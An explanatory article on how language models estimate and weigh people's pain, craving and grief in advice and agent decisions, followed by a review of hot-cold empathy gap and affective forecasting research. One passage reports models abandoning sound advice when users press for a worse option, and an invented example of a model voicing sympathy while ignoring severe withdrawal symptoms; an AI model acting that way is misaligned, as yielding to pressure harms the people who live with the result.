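# How well language models weigh the pain, craving and grief that their advice and actions cause

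## What felt costs are and how a model can misjudge them

Large language models are programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them whether to stop a medicine, how to change a diet or what to do after a death in the family. People also let them act as agents that book, order, cancel and accept offers themselves. Much of the harm from such choices is felt as pain, craving, hunger, boredom or grief. A model can estimate that harm badly, or estimate it well but give it too little or too much weight in what it recommends or does.

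A person who relies on a benzodiazepine to sleep may get little idea from a model of how hard it may be to stop. Benzodiazepines are sedatives, such as clonazepam, that doctors prescribe for anxiety and insomnia. In a similar case in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the mental-health part of an OpenAI test set, a user who does not want to see a doctor asks how to deal with withdrawal, but is not sure whether the drug is clonazepam or an antidepressant. The assistant mentions "potentially serious withdrawal, including increased anxiety and other symptoms". It suggests breathing exercises, a journal and enough water, then a pharmacist, and medical help if the symptoms become intense. It does not say how bad the nights may get, or for how many weeks. *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Brunner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with dose cuts of 5 to 10 percent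 every two to four weeks and warns that coming off completely may take months or years. Most of the studies behind the *Alliance for Sleep Clinical Practice Guideline on Switching or Deprescribing Hypnotic Medications* used larger cuts, of roughly 10 to 25 percent, so even specialists have no agreed schedule.

In the other case, the model acts as the user's agent. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on behalf of a user who has ordered food, has nothing to eat at home and cannot shop until the next day. The model must accept or refuse a partial refund in return for a later delivery. For an hour's delay, the refund at which a model was equally likely to accept or refuse ranged from under ten cents to about €52. Unlike the refund, which appears on a bank statement, the user's hunger isn't recorded unless somebody asks about it.

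### Felt cost, intervention and visceral state

A *felt cost* is the unpleasant experience a person has because of an intervention. An *intervention* is either a recommendation (stop the pill) or an action on the person's behalf (accept the refund). The term excludes money, time and health outcomes, even when these accompany the suffering. Two trials that Brunner and colleagues review illustrate the distinction. They had 70 patients between them, some of whom stopped their benzodiazepine at once while others tapered over seven or eight days. The two groups did not differ in how many patients quit, went back to the drug or became delirious, but those who tapered reported milder withdrawal and insomnia, after four days and for up to four weeks. The trials are too small to settle much, and their risk of bias is unclear, but on these results the advantage of tapering was almost entirely a lower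 felt cost.

Many felt costs are *visceral states*, meaning bodily or emotional states that press for relief, such as pain, hunger, craving or fear. In the standard description, from the economist George Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996), such a state directly affects how good or bad a person feels, usually for the worse, and also changes what the person wants. Hunger is unpleasant, and it makes food worth more and most other things worth less. Someone in withdrawal suffers and also wants the pill back, so an adviser who underrates the craving will probably misjudge whether the person can follow the plan. Loewenstein also argued that people give too little weight to visceral states that are in the future or the past, or that belong to someone else. Later research named this pattern the hot-cold empathy gap. When a model gives advice, the suffering at issue is nearly always someone else's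 and in the future.

### What a model has to go on

A language model learns about pain, withdrawal and hunger from what people have written about them. In pre-training, a company has the model predict the next words across an enormous body of text. The resulting *base model* can plausibly continue a patient forum, a drug leaflet or a novel, but it has no consistent tendency to help anyone. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. People write example answers for the model to imitate and compare the answers it produces, and the company adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, describe the result as a model that follows instructions and avoids harmful or inappropriate replies. How a model gives advice therefore depends heavily on what the people who trained it approved of.

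A model's answer also depends on the *prompt*, the text it receives, which often includes instructions from a company that the user never sees. Cedro and colleagues found an offer that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted or refused depending on a single blank space in the wording, even with the randomness in its answers set to zero. Models normally run with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models short written cases of acute pain and asked for a rating from 0 to 10. In one condition, two runs of the same prompt on Ministral 3 produced different ratings about 35 percent of the time. A single reply is therefore poor evidence of how a model judges suffering, and serious experiments repeat and reword their questions.

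### Predicting, weighing and expressing

Judging a felt cost takes three steps. The model has to *predict* how bad the feeling will be for this person and how long it will last. It has to *weigh* that prediction against whatever else is at stake, such as safety, money or a longer life. It also has to *express* the matter in conversation with the person. A mistake in predicting is a *forecast error*, the gap between the suffering a model predicts and the suffering people report. A mistake in weighing is a *weighting error*, the gap between the weight a model gives to a known amount of suffering and the weight that a chosen reference group, such as patients who have been through the treatment, gives it. The definition needs a reference group because there is no independent list of correct weights.

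Suppose a model predicts that benzodiazepine withdrawal will mean three poor nights. It warns the user about them, expresses sympathy, and recommends stopping on Friday because a clearer head is worth three poor nights. The advice is unsafe because the forecast is wrong, although the tone is fine and the model weighs the predicted harm sensibly. Stopping suddenly after long regular use can cause seizures and delirium, and Brunner and colleagues report that some patients have significant symptoms even when they taper gradually.

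A model's treatment decisions cannot be inferred from its pain ratings. Young and Matthews looked for racial and sex bias and found none that survived statistical correction, but their baseline figures show a gap between how models rated pain and how they treated it. Gemma 3 rated the pain in their six cases highest of four models, at 7.7 to 7.8 out of 10, and recommended a strong opioid in 28 or 29 percent of its answers. Qwen 3 rated the same pain lowest, at about 7.1, and recommended a strong opioid in 47 to 49 percent. These figures don't establish that either model made an error, because no clinician had reviewed the cases and there may be good reasons for Gemma 3's lower rate, such as the risks of opioids or the adequacy of a milder drug.

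A model can give sound advice but express it badly. *EmplifAI* (2026), a collection of Japanese dialogues between patients and supporters, describes a reply in which GPT pointed out the patient's mistake, said it was not too late to correct it and proposed constructive steps. Human raters seemed to care more about whether the supporter had understood the patient's pain. The steps may even have put more pressure on the patient, which would be a small felt cost of the reply itself.

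The reverse failure, in which a model acknowledges suffering but doesn't weigh it in its advice, is harder to notice because a reader is likely to take the acknowledgement as a sign that it did. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested models on 450 cases in which one party asks and another lives with the result: a parent and a child, an owner and a pet, an adult child and an ageing parent. In an invented example of the same kind, a daughter asks about her mother, who is coming off clonazepam and now barely sleeps. Brunner and colleagues would slow or pause the taper with symptoms that severe. The model answers warmly and accurately acknowledges how exhausting these weeks must be for them both, but it advises making the next cut on schedule, just as it would have if the mother had no symptoms.

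Mishra and colleagues also found that when the user pressed for the worse option, advice that had begun well turned bad more often than in a neutral conversation, by 10 to 51 percentage points depending on the model. In matched cases about older people, it made no clear difference overall whether the patient or the caregiver pressed, although only the patient would have to live with the consequences.

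Errors at different steps can also cancel. A model might overrate a pain, then give it too little weight, and end up recommending what patients would choose. Its advice could get worse if something corrected only the overestimate, as a patient's own rating might. In a pilot where the case text included such a rating, two of Young and Matthews's four models returned exactly that number every time, and the other two did so in 83 and 61 percent of answers. Deferring to the patient is reasonable, but in a model that makes both errors, the underweighting would remain and would then affect the advice.

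### Two neighbouring questions

Models are very good at sounding empathic, but that is separate from judging felt costs well. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews in which 19 of 19 effect sizes and 13 of 15 studies favoured AI replies over human ones. The paper also found that models tend to restate what the person wrote and reassure them that the feeling is normal, then give advice and information. An extended version of this template fitted 83 to 90 percent of the model replies in one sample and 60 to 83 percent in a second. Because nearly every reply opens the same way, the opening carries little information about how bad a particular situation is.

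Instructions also change a model's tone. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, asked GPT-4 for replies at a very high and a very low level of empathy to someone whose older colleague was heartbroken. The warm reply proposed a heartfelt gesture, while the cold one predicted that "she'll get over it" and suggested a coffee. The advice changed along with the tone, which is a reason to measure both rather than infer one from the other. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) takes this approach, using an audit prompt about what a reply does "separately from how it sounds".

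The other related question is whether the model itself feels anything. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, understanding what another person thinks and feels, from *affective empathy*, sharing the feeling. Williams and Rosman tested both in models from 2024. On a test of understanding emotions from short descriptions, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and psychology students scored 0.71. On a questionnaire about affective empathy, it scored 14, while psychology undergraduates average about 44. The low score is hard to interpret, since the questionnaire relies on self-report and a model may have learned to deny having feelings. It also matters less here because the part of empathy closest to weighing felt costs is a further component that Lee and colleagues list, the motivation to relieve another's distress. A model could in principle give a patient's pain due weight without sharing it, or share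 the pain and still weigh it badly.

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) offered models points in a game and attached pain penalties of varying intensity to some of the choices. Several models gave up points once the stated pain passed a threshold, while Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain at any intensity. The experiment bears on debates about whether models are sentient, but it doesn't test how they weigh felt costs as defined above, because those always fall on a person and the pain here was notionally the model's own. Keeling and colleagues also make an observation that applies to felt costs, which is that models can describe pain in detail, but it remains an open question whether they can reproduce how strongly pain influences a choice.

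### Harm in both directions

Doctors have made both kinds of mistake with the drugs in the opening example. In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. According to Brunner and colleagues, some prescribers misapplied it and stopped their patients' painkillers abruptly, with no plan for tapering. In April 2019 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2019), said it had received reports of serious withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain, psychological distress and suicide in physically dependent patients whose opioids were suddenly stopped or rapidly reduced. The FDA still tells prescribers to avoid sudden stops and rapid reductions. Giving a felt cost too little weight can also damage health, because a person who cannot bear a fast taper may turn to the illegal market, where counterfeit pills often contain fentanyl.

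The harm from overweighting is harder to notice. Brunner and colleagues report that many clinicians never bring up tapering and keep renewing benzodiazepine prescriptions, partly because they worry about withdrawal. The drugs' benefit for sleep fades within days or weeks, but the risks remain. In trials with people over 60, benzodiazepines for insomnia raised daytime sedation 3.8-fold and cognitive impairment 4.8-fold compared with placebo. Many patients say they would consider tapering if their doctor suggested it. A model that exaggerates withdrawal, or treats the dread of it as decisive, would keep these patients on the drug.

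A model that makes the same error can talk people out of an operation, a divorce or a move abroad. People tend to overestimate how long such things will hurt, which is called the impact bias, and a model that has learned this bias from their writing would confirm their fears. Agents can also be too protective. In the experiment by Cedro and colleagues, Mixtral turned down an offer of €1,000 for a ten-kilometre walk.

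Erring on the side of caution does not solve this, because it is often unclear which choice is safer. Brunner and colleagues discuss a study of 353,576 US patients in which those who stopped taking benzodiazepines had 1.6 times the risk of death of those who continued. The data did not show why people stopped or how fast, and many may have stopped because their health was failing. The guideline committee therefore still advises tapering for most older adults. It also advises slowing or pausing the taper if withdrawal symptoms become significant, and accepts that for some patients it is enough to lower the dose without stopping.

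## Why people who are not in pain or craving underrate it

People usually decide about future suffering while they feel fine. A patient agrees to a taper after a decent night's sleep, a smoker throws away the packet just after a cigarette, and the doctor who advises them is rarely in withdrawal. Since the 1990s psychologists and economists have studied what goes wrong in such decisions, mostly by asking people in one bodily state to predict what they will want in another. A person in a visceral state such as pain or craving is in a *hot state*, and a person free of it is in a *cold state*. People in either state can misjudge what the other is like, which is called the *hot-cold empathy gap*, but most of the evidence concerns people in a cold state who underrate the hot one.

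### Why an absent feeling counts for so little

Loewenstein argued that people knowingly act against their own interest because visceral states narrow their attention. As such a state grows stronger, a person focuses more on themselves, the present and whatever would relieve the state. A hungry person will make a short-sighted trade between food now and food tomorrow, but probably not between money now and money tomorrow. This influence is sensible at low intensity, as when someone slightly sleepy leaves work early, but at high intensity it can override deliberation altogether, so that a driver falls asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

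Loewenstein claimed that people give future visceral states too little weight and, separately, that they underestimate how much such states will change their own behaviour. The first is an error in weighing and the second an error in predicting, and his example of an alarm clock shows that they can push a decision in opposite directions. Someone who cares little about tomorrow morning's misery will readily put the clock across the room and get up on time, but someone who fails to predict how that misery will affect them will leave it by the bed and oversleep. Similarly, a patient who gives withdrawal little weight may be willing to start a taper, while one who mispredicts its effects may start without a plan for the third week.

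Loewenstein called his claims "propositions" because he considered them tentative. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) later explained the gap more fully in *Changing Places*. Emotions change what people notice, how close events seem, how they interpret what they see and what they feel inclined to do, and people have little insight into these changes. Someone imagining a craving may therefore picture an unpleasant sensation but not how it makes everything else seem unimportant.

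### Projection bias as a formula

Economists have a formal version of the gap, called *projection bias*. In the model of Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. *Utility* is the economist's number for how much a person gets out of something, and it depends here on the person's state as well as on the thing itself:

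predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility as if in the present state

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 the person expects to feel in the future exactly as they feel now.

Loewenstein and colleagues review an experiment on hunger by Read and van Leeuwen that provides numbers for the formula. Office workers chose a snack a week in advance. They would receive it either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and they made the choice at one of those same two times. The percentages are the shares who chose an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar, over an apple or a banana.

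| State when choosing | Will be hungry | Will have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten | 56% | 26% |

Suppose that people choose correctly when their present and future states match, so that 78 percent is the right figure for a hungry afternoon and 26 percent for after lunch. Workers who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon should then have reached 78 percent, but only 56 percent took the unhealthy snack. Percentages of choices are not utilities, but treating them as if they were gives a rough idea of α:

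56 = (1 − α) × 78 + α × 26, so α = 22 ÷ 52, or about 0.42

These workers anticipated a little under 60 percent of the coming change. The same calculation for hungry workers choosing for after lunch gives an α of about 0.31, so they also erred, but in the opposite direction. Lack of experience can't explain either result, because everybody gets hungry every day.

Loewenstein and colleagues warn that a single α is too simple for general use, because it implies that a person is exactly as bad at predicting thirst as at predicting a craving for cocaine. The model also assumes that people correctly predict the direction of change. Noise may be an exception, since people expect to get used to it but in some studies became more irritated. When people do adapt, as many do to illness, the model predicts that they will overestimate the suffering beforehand, so it is also relevant to the impact bias.

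### Craving for nicotine and opioids

Michael Sayette and colleagues tested the gap for cigarettes in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008). They recruited 98 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting (Yong, *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings*, 2008). The hot group came to a first session after 12 hours without smoking, confirmed by a breath test, and held a lit cigarette without smoking it. The cold group smoked right up to the session and held a roll of tape. Both groups stated the smallest payment they would accept to delay smoking by five minutes in a second session. All of them would come to that session after 12 hours without a cigarette and would hold a lit one. A comparison group attended only the second session.

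In that second session everyone could revise their price. Nearly half of the cold group raised it, compared with a quarter of the hot group, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trouble Quitting?*. The cold group's average price rose significantly, while the hot group's fell slightly.

The hot group helps rule out another explanation, which is that people generally favour the present, so any smoker might ask for more money with the cigarette in hand than they did days earlier. The hot group also moved from a distant choice to an immediate one, and its price did not rise. Yong suggests that these smokers remembered how hard the wait had been, but they made their first estimate while craving, so the result would look the same if they had remembered nothing. The gap is only an average tendency, since more than half of the cold group did not raise their price.

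*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment in which opioid users showed a similar pattern. For eight weeks, Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a substitute. The participants made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine that they would get in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median participant valued the extra dose at $35 just after a regular dose and at $60 just before one, when they were craving. A preference for the present cannot explain the difference, since the extra dose and the waiting time were the same in both cases. Craving participants valued an extra dose at $75 if they could have it immediately.

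Thirteen people is a very small sample, although each made repeated choices. Both experiments also measured how much people wanted a drug, and only indirectly how bad they felt without it. A smoker might pay a lot for a cigarette and still describe the craving as fairly mild. For advice about quitting, the wanting matters at least as much as the discomfort, because the wanting determines whether the person can carry out the plan.

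Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, came closer to measuring unpleasantness. They showed 27 people pictures of 50 foods that most people dislike, such as pigs' feet, canned oysters and a large dollop of wasabi, and asked how much they would pay, from nothing to $4, to avoid eating each one. In the first round the choices were imaginary. In the second, a computer picked one food and a random price at the end, and anyone who had bid less than that price had to eat two or three spoonfuls. People bid more when the choice was real, whereas for things people like, imaginary bids usually exceed real ones, presumably because spending imaginary money is painless. In the imaginary round, participants apparently underrated the disgust by more than they underrated the pain of paying.

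Brain scans were consistent with this interpretation. Activity in the insula and the amygdala, regions linked to disgust and fear, was different during real choices. But Kang and Camerer deliberately always ran the imaginary round first, so some of the increase may have come from seeing the same foods a second time.

### Labour and the memory of pain

In a 1984 study, Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather avoid it, but most of them changed their minds once they were in labour and in pain. None did so before labour began. Loewenstein took this as evidence against the rival explanation that people simply discount whatever is far away, because some women should then have changed their minds as the date approached. Women who had given birth before also reversed their preference.

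A later report from a hospital in Stanford, *Survey of the Factors Associated with a Woman's Choice*, also found that many women who arrived with little desire for an epidural wanted one during labour. It suggests that many had no clear idea how severe the pain would be. It also says the hospital may have been using epidurals as its standard way of getting women through the hard part of labour. The researchers questioned the women only after delivery, so the women may have misremembered what they had wanted.

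Neither study establishes which preference was mistaken. A woman who wanted to avoid anaesthesia may have underrated the pain, but on Loewenstein's account severe pain also pushes aside goals she may still care about the next day. A sensible adviser would describe the pain beforehand and keep both options open, without treating either preference as the true one.

Loewenstein's explanation for why experienced mothers had not learned from earlier births is partly that memory stores pain badly. He draws on a survey by Morley (1993), who asked people to recall a painful event and then asked exactly what they remembered. Of these people, 41 percent could recall nothing of the sensation, and not one felt the pain again. People remember the intensity of pain better than this might suggest. About half of the studies of labour pain found that women recalled its strength accurately or even exaggerated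 it slightly. But people seem unable to call the feeling back as they can a tune or a face.

People who are not in pain or craving remember the circumstances of a past feeling instead of the feeling itself. When researchers asked people about times they had felt each of 12 emotions, they overwhelmingly described what had happened and said little about the feeling. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry noticed that people describing pain also tend to name a weapon or an injury, such as a hammer coming down on the spine or a bone broken at the joint.

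Some of Loewenstein's evidence comes from people who gave in under interrogation. A researcher who had interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror told him about people who betrayed friends or confessed to invented crimes after hours of forced standing or nights without sleep. Years later they were haunted by what they had done, perhaps because they could no longer understand how such seemingly mild methods had broken them. An analysis of 220 American airmen held prisoner in the Korean War described similar guilt. If people who have been deprived of sleep can later see it as mild, a rested official deciding whether it is acceptable is in an even worse position to judge. However, this evidence comes from recollections that others collected and interpreted, not from experiments.

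People can remember an event as worse than it was when it is easy to picture, such as a visit to the dentist, a cut or a broken bone. Thinking about such events produces dread, and there is evidence that people later remember what they had expected to feel. Loewenstein concluded that people will be especially likely to underestimate sadness, depression and discomforts that are hard to picture vividly. By that reasoning, someone considering a taper would tend to underrate weeks of poor sleep and low mood, while someone considering an injection might well overrate the pain of the needle.

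### Judging somebody else's pain

People mostly judge another person's feelings by starting from themselves. Van Boven and colleagues describe this as a process with two steps. A person first estimates how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjusts for any differences they see between themselves and that person. An error in the first step carries over to the final judgment even if the adjustment is perfect.

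In one experiment, people at a university gym read about three hikers lost without food or water. Some read the story before exercising and others afterwards, when they were hot and thirsty. Before exercise, 57 percent thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88 percent after exercise. People's guesses about themselves shifted similarly, from 61 to 92 percent, and statistically accounted for the whole effect of exercise on their guesses about the hikers. Because the hikers were fictional, the experiment shows that passing thirst changes the judgement, but not which group was closer to the truth.

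Other experiments had a correct answer to check predictions against. People who did not face an embarrassing performance, such as dancing to "Super Freak" in front of an audience for $5, overestimated how willing others would be to go through with it. Rewarding accuracy does not remove the error, at least for small losses. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without a mug, who earned money for a good guess, thought the owners would ask for $4.39.

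Having been through something similar does not always help people understand what someone else is going through. New mothers reported more concern for other women who had just given birth, and a greater sense of understanding them, than pregnant women who had never had a child. But they were no better at identifying what those women were thinking in recorded interviews. People also use a loose standard for what counts as similar. When Van Boven and colleagues asked students to imagine either a man treated for testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died at birth, about half offered a comparable experience of their own, including anger at a professor over an unfair grade.

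Doctors and nurses are usually not in pain themselves when they assess a patient's pain, so the empathy gap account predicts that they will underrate and undertreat it. Clinicians do tend to rate patients' pain lower than the patients do, and in the United States how much lower can depend on the patient's race. The empathy gap is only one possible reason. A nurse who has seen hundreds of injuries may be comparing the patient with much worse cases, and a doctor who worries about addiction may suspect exaggeration. No instrument can show whose rating is right, so researchers normally use the patient's own rating as the standard.

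How much people draw on their own feelings also depends on whom they are judging. In *More Than Skin Deep* (2012), O'Brien and Ellsworth questioned some people outdoors in winter and gave others salty snacks without water. People who were cold overestimated how much the cold bothered someone else, and people who were thirsty did the same with thirst. Both effects disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. In the winter experiment, the other person was a lost hiker described as either a left-wing Democrat or a right-wing Republican.

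O'Brien and Ellsworth see this as an obstacle to understanding the pain of people on the other side. The result can also be interpreted more favourably. If being cold makes people exaggerate how cold others feel, then ignoring their own shivering could make their judgements more accurate. It would make their judgements worse when their own discomfort is the best available clue to somebody else's.

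A person can also predict another's pain correctly and still do little about it. Kang and Camerer cite experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people said they would give up more money to spare others mild electric shocks than they actually gave up when the shocks were real. With the disgusting foods, people instead paid more when the choice was real. This may be because the people paying would have felt the disgust themselves, whereas the shocks would have hurt somebody else. If so, what people say they would sacrifice for others is a poor measure of how much weight they give to others' suffering.

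### Where the account is weaker

Many of these experiments have small samples, and Loewenstein worked on a large share of them, including those on smokers, buprenorphine and the lost hikers. Other researchers ran the winter and salty-snack experiments, which confirmed that people project their own state onto others but did not test whether people in a cold state underrate a hot one.

In a field experiment reported in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*, Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019) followed 397 smokers in 16 large American metropolitan areas for 12 weeks. The researchers paid the smokers for not smoking in certain weeks, checked a random subset with saliva tests, and repeatedly asked the smokers how much such payments would be worth to them in future. The smokers overestimated their chance of staying off cigarettes by nearly 40 percentage points.

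*Present bias*, an extra preference for whatever is immediate, may explain much of this apparent empathy gap. In the researchers' model, the smokers only partly knew they had this bias. A smoker with present bias can foresee the craving accurately and still be wrong about whether they will give in to it. Chaloupka and colleagues estimated that present bias lowered the value these smokers placed on quitting by $2,635, while projection bias lowered it by only $390.

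The projection bias that they did find was a hot-state error. In the second month, some of the smokers went through a programme that paid them to stop, which made abstinence worth 0.56 more units of utility to them afterwards in the researchers' model. Before the programme, the smokers' own valuations implied a benefit of only 0.13 units, less than a quarter of the change, which gives an α of 1 − 0.13 ÷ 0.56, or 0.77. After the programme, the same smokers' valuations implied that it had made things slightly worse, which would require an α of 1.15. Because α cannot exceed 1 in the formula, the researchers concluded that simple projection bias does not explain their data. However, the second estimate is imprecise, and the evidence that the two differ is fairly weak.

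A smoker who is trying to quit can make two kinds of error at once. Just after a cigarette, they may underrate the craving they will feel that night. Because they are addicted, they may also fail to see that abstinence will feel more worthwhile in two months. Good advice would correct both errors by warning them about the first days and encouraging them about the months after. Chaloupka and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether the momentary craving or the longer addiction matters more for the decision to quit.

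Loewenstein told Social Science Space that people make their worst mistakes in cold states and never seem to learn from experience. It is hard to say whether he is right about the worst mistakes, because researchers have looked much less often for errors made in hot states. Van Boven and colleagues suspect that this is because the cold-state error is more useful for explaining problems such as addiction. Hot states can also distort judgements about the future. Loewenstein gives the example of a sick person who cancels appointments for later in the week and is well the next day.

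People who are not in pain can also overestimate the pain of others. Edward Gibson, a vaudeville performer who felt no pain, used to let an audience member stick 50 or 60 pins into him, up to the pinheads. The spectators could not imagine that it didn't hurt. The case fits Loewenstein's point about vivid events, since pins are easy to picture, but it fits poorly with any general rule that comfortable people underrate pain.

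### Which parts of the mechanism need a body

The formula for projection bias combines the future feeling with the present one, so it cannot apply to something that is never hungry, thirsty or in pain. Something that has never been in pain also has no memory of pain to fade. A system without a body therefore could not have the hot-cold empathy gap in this strict sense, though it might make other mistakes about suffering.

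Other parts of the account do not depend on having a body. Any decision-maker can give too little weight to what another person will feel. Written descriptions of pain often name its cause and leave out the feeling, and many people write about their worst nights long afterwards, when they feel fine. A language model could in principle learn to underestimate such feelings from these texts, but experiments are needed to find out whether models do. A model would also lack the correction that people eventually get, as when Sayette's smokers came back for a second session, felt the craving and could change their price.

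## Why people overrate how long losses and illness will hurt

The cravings and pains that people underrate mostly last minutes, hours or days. When people imagine the months or years after losing a job, a partner or their health, they tend to make the opposite mistake and expect to be more unhappy, and for longer, than people in that situation usually are. Psychologists call the prediction of feelings *affective forecasting*. In most studies of it, researchers ask people how they will feel after some event, then ask the same people, or similar ones, how they feel once it has happened.

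### What people predict well and badly

In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) divide a forecast of how someone will feel into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be and how long it will last. People are rarely wrong about the first. In a staged dating game, every student who made a forecast expected to be in a better mood after winning a date than after losing one, and on average the winners were in a better mood than the losers.

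People also usually predict the right emotion, unless they picture the wrong situation. Woodzicka and LaFrance asked a group of women to imagine a job interview that included three sexually harassing questions. Most predicted they would feel angry, and 68 percent said they would refuse to answer at least one question. When an interviewer asked other women the questions, they mainly felt fear, and all of them answered all three.

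When people predict their feelings, they most often misjudge how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. The impact bias covers several mistakes, because a person may expect a feeling to come on faster, become stronger or fade more slowly than it does. Most studies measure the feeling only once, so they can show that a forecast for a given day was too gloomy, but not which of these mistakes caused the error.

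The bias can be large. In a study of student housing, first-year students who were about to be randomly assigned to houses predicted how happy they would be in each one a year later. On a scale from 1 to 7, they expected to average 3.43 in an undesirable house and 5.96 in a desirable one. A year later, the actual averages were 5.37 and 5.45. The students had focused on differences between the houses, such as looks and location, and neglected what would stay the same, including their roommates, who would move with them and who turned out to matter more.

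### Focalism

Part of the explanation is *focalism*, the tendency to think about one event and leave out the rest of life. Someone imagining life after a divorce pictures the divorce but not the meetings, meals or broken washing machine, so they expect to think about the divorce most of the time and therefore to be unhappy most of the time. In reality, other things soon take up their attention, including some that nobody could have foreseen.

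Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, tested whether people predict their happiness more accurately after thinking through an ordinary day. Two months before a game, 27 football fans at the University of Virginia predicted how happy they would be in the days after a win and after a defeat. Some first filled in a "diary" for a day just after the game, estimating what they would do in each of its 24 hours. Virginia won. On a nine-point scale, fans who had not filled in the diary had expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual the next day, but were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Fans who had filled it in had expected to be only 0.08 points happier, and were 0.54 points less happy. Filling in the diary had cut the error from 1.57 points to 0.62.

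With so few fans, the difference between the two errors was only marginally significant. The diary group also happened to start out somewhat happier, so it had less room to predict a rise. But a larger group of students also made more moderate predictions after filling in the diary, mainly because they expected to think about the game less. They were right to expect this, since only three of 283 answers mentioned Saturday's game when Wilson and colleagues asked fans early in the week what had been on their minds. Fans of Virginia Tech, which had just lost to its local rival, were about as happy as usual.

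### Immune neglect

Focalism applies equally to joy and misery, but another mechanism applies only to misery. After a setback, people find reasons why it was unfair, unimportant or for the best. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) call these habits the psychological immune system and argue that people forget about them when predicting how they will feel, an oversight known as immune neglect.

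In their clearest experiment, women at the University of Texas applied for a $25 job giving opinions on products. Half knew that a single business student would decide alone, based on barely relevant questions. The other half knew that three students would ask relevant questions and reject an applicant only if all three judged her unfit. The researchers then rejected everyone. An unfair rejection should be easier to explain away, so the women should recover from it sooner. The table shows the results for the 39 women who had also made predictions, as changes from their happiness on arrival, on a ten-point scale.

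| Decision | Predicted, at once | Felt, at once | Predicted, after 10 minutes | Felt, after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |
| Unfair | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |

The women made almost the same predictions for both kinds of rejection. Ten minutes later, only those with an easy excuse had returned to their starting mood. Focalism cannot explain this difference, because the women did nothing in those ten minutes that could have distracted one group more than the other.

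Other parts of the table fit the theory less well. The women had overrated their misery even for the first moment, before they had much time to explain anything away. Those with a fair rejection felt worse after ten minutes than at first, though by then they should have begun to recover. The difference between the two groups after ten minutes was statistically significant, but the test of the whole pattern was not.

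Gilbert and colleagues suspect that this kind of self-persuasion works best when people do not notice it. If so, an adviser who tells someone that they will soon find reasons not to mind may make those reasons harder to believe. It is probably safer to say that most people in this position feel better sooner than they expected.

### The dispute over the questions

Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that researchers' questions had inflated the bias. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and then say how happy they will be "in general". After the election, they again say how happy they are in general, but this time nobody mentions the election. If they took the first question to be about their feelings towards the result, they predicted those feelings but later reported their general happiness.

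Levine's group tested this on 394 students who had a clear preference in the 2008 US presidential election. Supporters of John McCain, who lost, predicted that their happiness would be about 3 out of 9, whether they were asked about life in general or about Barack Obama's victory. Those who later rated their happiness in general were much happier than predicted, while those who rated their happiness about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as predicted. In a follow-up with other students, at least three quarters of those who answered the general question said they had thought it was about the election.

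The same paper combined 84 earlier studies. It measured the gap between how people expected to feel and how they actually felt in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. When researchers asked people how they felt in general, some time after the event, the gap was 0.80. When they asked how people felt about the event itself after a delay, the gap was 0.37, and when they asked about the event immediately, it disappeared.

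Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified or miscoded others, and included experiments designed to remove the bias. According to Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Wilson and Gilbert's own figures were 0.53 for delayed questions about the event and 0.50 for immediate ones. Both estimates are fragile because each rests on only seven studies. They also depend on how studies are classified. Levine's group listed the job experiment among the delayed studies, although the women also gave a rating right after reading the rejection letter and were already less unhappy than they had predicted.

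Levine and colleagues added an experiment with a newspaper story about a child's death to support counting even short pauses as delays. On a nine-point scale of how bad they would feel after reading the full story, people who had read only a summary predicted an average of 4.92. Those who rated their feelings immediately after reading it averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who watched a neutral two-minute video before rating their feelings averaged 2.93, so the forecast was roughly right immediately after reading but far too high two minutes later.

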